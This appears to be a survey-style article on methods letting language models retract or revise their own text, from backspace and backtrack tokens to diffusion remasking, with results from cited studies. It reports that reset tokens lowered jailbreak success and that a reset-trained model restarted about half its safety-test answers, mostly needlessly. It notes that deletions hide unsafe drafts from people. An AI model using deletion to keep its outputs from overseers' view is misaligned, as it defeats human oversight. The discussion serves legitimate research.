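The backspace examples made no difference under the usual loss. On an addition task, the new loss helped only slightly without backspace examples, so the method seems to need both. The multiplication scores have a margin of about 4 points.

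When Cundy and Ermon replaced the last token of a news article with a random one, the trained model usually deleted it immediately. In one case the random word happened to fit. The text read *A recount is not automatic, operations*, and the model continued with *manager Michael McLaughlin said*. In four addition problems where the answer began with wrong digits, the model deleted those digits every time but still got two of the final answers wrong.

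Using the backspace adds almost no computation, but training a model to use it is slow. On long texts, a training step took more than five times as long as usual, because the model had to generate text during training and the new loss takes more computation.

### Going back one step of reasoning

For reasoning, a whole step is a more natural unit to delete than a token. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, trained small Llama models on 500,000 examples of four-number Countdown. Half were correct solutions. The other half contained the beginning of a correct solution, followed by a wrong step and a special "backtrack" token. As with the backspace, the loss excluded the wrong step.

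When the model solves a puzzle, a program samples $N$ continuations. It keeps those without the backtrack token as candidates. It takes some of the others, removes their last step and has the model continue again from there. At the end, it chooses the candidate to which the model gives the highest average probability per token. These are the results for the 1-billion-parameter model on new targets:

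| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Trained on correct solutions, one answer | 28.9% |
| Trained with the backtrack token, one answer | 27.1% |
| 32 continuations, none rolled back | 72.1% |
| 32 continuations, one round of rolling back | 73.8% |

Nearly all of the gain came before the program rolled anything back. The backtrack token helped mainly as a warning that let the program discard bad attempts. It did this better than a separately trained scoring model, which reached at most 40.7% when choosing among several answers. Allowing more than one round of rolling back added very little.

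Yang and colleagues also trained the model on the correct solutions that this search had found. After one round of training, a single answer written without deletions was nearly as accurate as the search, and after three rounds it was more accurate. The experiments cover only Countdown, and the 3-billion-parameter model did worse than the smaller one.

A program can also decide what to erase without any signal from the model. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, divide each solution into segments and measure the model's uncertainty at every token by its entropy,

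$$H_t = -\sum_v P(v) \log P(v)$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is high when many next tokens are about equally probable. If a segment is too uncertain, the program erases it and samples again from the same point, reusing the stored keys and values of everything before it. The limit becomes more lenient with each attempt, and after a fixed number of attempts the program accepts whatever the model writes.

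They used this method in reinforcement learning on 51,000 mathematics problems. Qwen3 4B trained this way averaged 48.5% accuracy on AIME 2026, compared with 44.5% when trained with the best competing method. For Qwen3 8B, the averages were 51.3% and 50.8%. However, uncertainty is an imperfect sign of error. A model can be confident about a wrong step, or uncertain because two approaches would both work.

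### Deletions that only the user sees

Models trained to take back unsafe answers mostly keep the discarded text in their context. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave models a reset token. When a model writes it, the program hides the answer so far, and the model starts again. The researchers suggest that keeping the discarded text in the context can help the model write a safer answer.

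They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B on 12,260 pairs of ordinary answers and 1,367 pairs in which one answer was safe and the other unsafe. From the unsafe answers they made examples that begin badly, reset and continue with the safe answer. Training the models to imitate these examples had little effect, and Llama reset in only 0.2% of its answers to the safety tests. The models did not reset often until a second stage of training, which compared good and bad uses of the reset token. The share of unsafe answers then fell to 1.5% for Llama, compared with 5.2% after the same training without resets. For Gemma, it fell from 10.8% to 6.1%. Scores for helpfulness stayed about the same.

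Llama now reset in about half of its answers to the safety tests, although only about one answer in twenty would have been unsafe without the token. Most of the resets were probably unnecessary. Resetting delayed the first visible word by about a second on average and reduced the useful text produced per second by about 12%. Making the token slightly less probable removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. In ordinary conversations, the models almost never reset.

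When sampling was more random, one answer from a model with the reset token was safer on average than the safer of two answers from a model without it. The token also reduced the success rate of deliberate attempts to get round the safety training from 50–85% to 3–60%, depending on the model and method. Zhang and colleagues warn that mistakes in facts or reasoning may be harder for a model to recognize than unsafe text.

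Resetting a long answer because of one bad sentence also discards the rest of it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models to write a token that names the type of problem, then another that gives the number of tokens to remove. A program then removes that many tokens from the output. If text is displayed after a short delay, the program can remove them before the user sees them. The model's stored keys and values don't change, so it can still attend to the removed tokens.

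For the first stage of training, they took 300,000 good answers and inserted unsafe passages, so they knew exactly what to remove and how the answer should continue. In the second stage, another language model judged what the trained model wrote, and the reward depended on the outcome:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safe answer without any deletion | +1 |
| Unsafe passage removed, good continuation | +1 |
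| Unsafe passage removed, poor continuation | −0.2 |
| Harmless passage removed | −0.5 |
| Unsafe passage left in place | −1 |

On a set of harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 24–28% to 1–2%. Scores on knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed. Training one model took about 800 GPU hours.

Sel and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning also taught the models to avoid writing unsafe text in the first place, but their test suggests that this effect was small. When they prevented a trained model from using the deletion tokens, the share of unsafe answers rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the 22% for reinforcement learning without backtracking. This may be because the model gets the same reward for removing an unsafe passage as for never writing one.

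### Writing with a cursor

A model with a cursor can go back to an early word without deleting everything after it. *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) describes small models that choose whether to insert a token, move the cursor, delete the token to its left or stop. A separate program carries out these actions and stores the current text.

The transformer's input is the list of its own past actions, not the edited text. Each new action goes at the end of that list, so inserting a word in the middle of the text takes the same amount of computation as any other step. This is consistent with the argument that only edits at the end take little computation. However, the model has to infer from its past actions what the text now looks like, and a deleted token remains in the list.

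Diab trained models with 100 million and 300 million parameters. The training data came from a program that generated orders in which someone could have written each text, not from a large collection of recorded writing sessions. To teach deletion, the program inserted a wrong token before 5% of the tokens and immediately deleted it. The wrong token was usually a word from nearby in the same text.

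The models learned to correct the mistakes they had practised on and few others. This is how likely they were to delete a token that Diab had planted as if they had just written it:

| Planted token | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|
| Repetition of the previous word | 85–87% |
| Another word from nearby | 51–53% |
| Random word | 14–19% |
| Plausible but different word | 5% |
| Correct word | 4% |

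A language model's most likely mistakes are plausible wrong words, and the models deleted these hardly more often than correct words.

The cursor was mostly a disadvantage for writing new text. Two strong language models used as judges usually preferred the text of an ordinary model of the same size, though a third judge slightly preferred Reviser's at the smaller size. In a series of shorter training runs, the text got better as the models moved the cursor less. Reviser needed 1.2 to 1.5 actions for each token it kept, so it used somewhat more computation than an ordinary model.

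The cursor was more useful for editing an existing draft, because the model doesn't have to rewrite the unchanged parts. After training on about a billion tokens of edits, the editing version needed a third as many steps as a model that rewrote the whole text. It also scored 4.5 to 7.2 points higher on SARI, which measures how well a model makes the right changes and leaves the rest alone. But the smaller version scored 57.6, slightly below the 57.9 for returning every draft unchanged. The rewriting model was better at correcting grammar.

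### Filling in blanks over several passes

A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills in some of them on each pass, rather than writing from left to right. Like BERT, it can use the words on both sides of each blank.

To train such a model, a program picks a number $t$ between 0 and 1 at random and replaces each token of a text with a blank with probability $t$. The model then predicts the missing tokens. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, note that this is how BERT learns, except that the share of blanks varies. The loss for a text $x$ is

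$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i \text{ blank}} \log P_\theta(x_i \mid z)\right]$$

where $z$ is the text with its blanks and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the random choices. Dividing by $t$ prevents texts with many blanks from dominating the loss. Because $t$ varies, the model learns to continue from any stage, from a row of blanks to a text with one word missing.

Here is an invented example with four words:

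```
Start     ___   ___    ___   ___
Pass 1    ___   ___    ___   boats
Pass 2    she   sell   ___   boats
Pass 3    she   sell   old   boats
```

The mistake happens in pass 2, when the model fills two blanks at once. Suppose it gives *she* and *they* a 50% probability each for the first word, and *sells* and *sell* 50% each for the second. These probabilities are reasonable, but the program picks the two words separately, so half the time the words don't agree. If it filled one blank at a time, the second choice could depend on the first, but writing the text would take as many passes as it has words.

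Diffusion models can fill in tokens in a flexible order, which helps on some puzzles. In Sudoku, a model can start with the cells that have only one possible number, wherever they are. On the path-star task, it can start at the goal and work backwards, so diffusion models can get their good results there without revising anything.

### Why a filled blank stays filled

People often say that diffusion models can revise their output freely. Tarım and Onan (2025), in *Can You Detect the Difference?*, write that a left-to-right model can't change earlier tokens, while a diffusion model can revise an early token that later looks inconsistent. *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) lists "flexible editing" among the main advantages of diffusion.

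The standard method only fills blanks, so it cannot change a word it has already written. In pass 3 of the example, the model has access to both *she* and *sell*, but *she sell* stays and can mislead the model about the remaining blanks. *Provably adaptive sampling with uniform and remasking discrete diffusion models* (2026) describes how early mistakes can spread in this way.

Kuleshov and colleagues trace the limitation to training. Training examples have some words replaced with blanks but never with other words, so every word the model can read is correct. Teacher forcing similarly trains a left-to-right model only on correct earlier tokens. A masked diffusion model therefore gets no more practice than a left-to-right one at recognizing a wrong word in its own text.

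The term "remasking" is confusing because, in the usual method for LLaDA, a well-known open diffusion model, it refers to discarding predictions that were never part of the text. On each pass, the model predicts a token for every blank. The program keeps the predictions with the highest probability and turns the rest back into blanks. The predictions it keeps are final.

### Reopening finished words

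True remasking turns finished words back into blanks. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) introduces a method called ReMDM, in which a finished token $x_i$ has some probability $\sigma$ of becoming a blank again on each pass:

$$P(\text{next } z_i) = \begin{cases} 1-\sigma & \text{for } z_i = x_i \\ \sigma & \text{for } z_i = \text{blank} \end{cases}$$

In the example, *sell* might become a blank again after pass 3. With *she* in place, the model would very probably write *sells*. If *she* became the blank instead, the model would write *they*, which also fixes the agreement error.

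The method works on an existing model without retraining. *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) explains that the program can turn words back into blanks while keeping the expected share of blanks at each stage the same as in training. The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) points out that the number of passes can then exceed the number of words, so a user can get better text by using more computation.

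However, reopening words at random is wasteful. If $\sigma$ is 10%, every word, right or wrong, has a 65% chance of being reopened at least once in ten passes. It is better to choose which words to reopen. According to *Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026), ReMDM reopens words the model has little confidence in, while a method called WINO drafts the whole text and then withdraws selected parts of it. Another method, PRISM, trains an additional scoring function for an existing model.

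Even with a good choice, each correction takes at least two steps, one to make the blank and one to fill it. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) proposes a model that replaces one word with another directly. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also adds token editing to a large diffusion model.

In uniform diffusion, a program replaces some words in the training text with random words from the vocabulary instead of blanks, and the model has to restore the original. Any word the model reads might be wrong, so it learns to change words already in the text. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, masked models usually train faster and predict text better, while uniform models can produce text in fewer passes because they can repair the mistakes this causes.

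### Speed and quality of large diffusion models

That ability to repair mistakes is useful largely because it makes models faster. Filling many blanks at once causes errors like *she sell*, and a model that can fix them afterwards can afford to fill more at a time. Kuleshov and colleagues compare three families of open models:

| | LLaDA | DiffusionGemma | Nemotron Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8–100 billion | 26 billion | 3–35 billion |
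| Tokens in a block | 32 | 256 | 16 |
| Type of diffusion | masked | uniform | masked |
| How it revises | remasking or self-correction | built in | remasking or self-correction |
| Starting point | trained from scratch | Gemma 4 | Mistral and Nemotron models |

All three write in blocks, finishing each block over several passes before starting the next. In DiffusionGemma, a finished block goes through a causal encoder, which stores its keys and values for later blocks to use. The model can change any word in the current block, but it can't change an error in an earlier block, just as a left-to-right model can't change what it has already written. It can still write a correction in a later block, since it keeps Gemma 4's ability to reason before answering.

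According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the model generates a block of 256 tokens in about 12 passes, or roughly 20 tokens per pass. It produces about 1,500 tokens a second on one H100 data-centre chip. The best methods for speeding up left-to-right models, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them, produce about 3 to 6 tokens per pass.

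The advantage is greatest when a chip serves one user at a time. A left-to-right model then spends most of its time moving weights out of memory, and the processor is often idle. A diffusion model uses that spare capacity by working on 256 positions at once. When many people use the same chip, the processor can handle their requests together, which leaves less capacity idle.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that the model is worse than the Gemma 4 model it came from. The conversion used less than a tenth as many training tokens as the original model, so more training might narrow the gap. Training from scratch may also be less efficient. Kuleshov and colleagues cite an estimate that diffusion needs 16 times as much computation to predict text equally well, though later studies have improved on this.

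Diffusion isn't always fast, either. Tarım and Onan tested the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA using 128 passes to write 128 tokens, and the model reprocessed the whole text on each pass. Diab measured that LLaDA needs 75 to 150 times as much computation as a left-to-right model of the same size when it uses 64 to 128 passes, and takes 7 to 8 times as long when it uses 128.

### What deletion gains and loses

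These methods differ in whether the model can still use what it has removed:

| Method | What disappears from the output | Can the model still attend to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Backspace | last token | no |
| Self-backtracking | last reasoning step | no |
| Reset token | whole answer so far | yes |
| "Remove this many tokens" | end of the answer | yes |
| Reviser | token left of the cursor | yes, in the list of actions |
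| Remasking | any token in the current block | no |

When the model can't attend to the removed text, the mistake can't influence what follows. A written correction doesn't guarantee this. In most of the models Ding tested, a retracted *Thursday* still affected later predictions. Removing text also shortens the context, which saves memory and computation in a long search with many failures.

But the model also loses the evidence that it failed. After a backspace, the remaining text is exactly what it was before the mistake, so the model gives every next token the same probability as before. If it writes a particular wrong token with probability $p$ and always deletes it, it will do so

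$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

times on average before it writes something else. That is nine times if $p$ is 90%. If the program always picks the most probable token, the model never gets out of the loop. A model that deleted each wrong seahorse emoji could go on forever, while the user saw only a pause.

A model that deletes a failed step without a trace may try it again, just as a Countdown player may retry 2 × 5 after forgetting that it led nowhere. In Wolf and colleagues' analysis of written search, each failure makes a step less likely by a factor that depends on $\eta$. Deleting the failure without a trace amounts to setting $\eta$ to zero, so the step stays as likely as before. Yang and colleagues found that repeated rollbacks produced less and less variety, which helps explain why further rounds hardly improved the results. Wang and colleagues' program counts the attempts and eventually accepts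 one, so it keeps a minimal record that the model doesn't have.

Complete deletion is therefore best for slips, such as a repeated word or a stray character, where the model is likely to do better on a second try. But in a search, a failed attempt contains information worth keeping. A program could replace a long failed attempt with a short note of what didn't work, which would save most of the space and still discourage the model from repeating the attempt.

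Deletion also hides mistakes from people. Someone who reads only the final answers of Zhang and colleagues' Llama model would find almost nothing unsafe and wouldn't know that the model had restarted half of them. The operator has to keep the discarded text to learn how often the model begins an unsafe answer.
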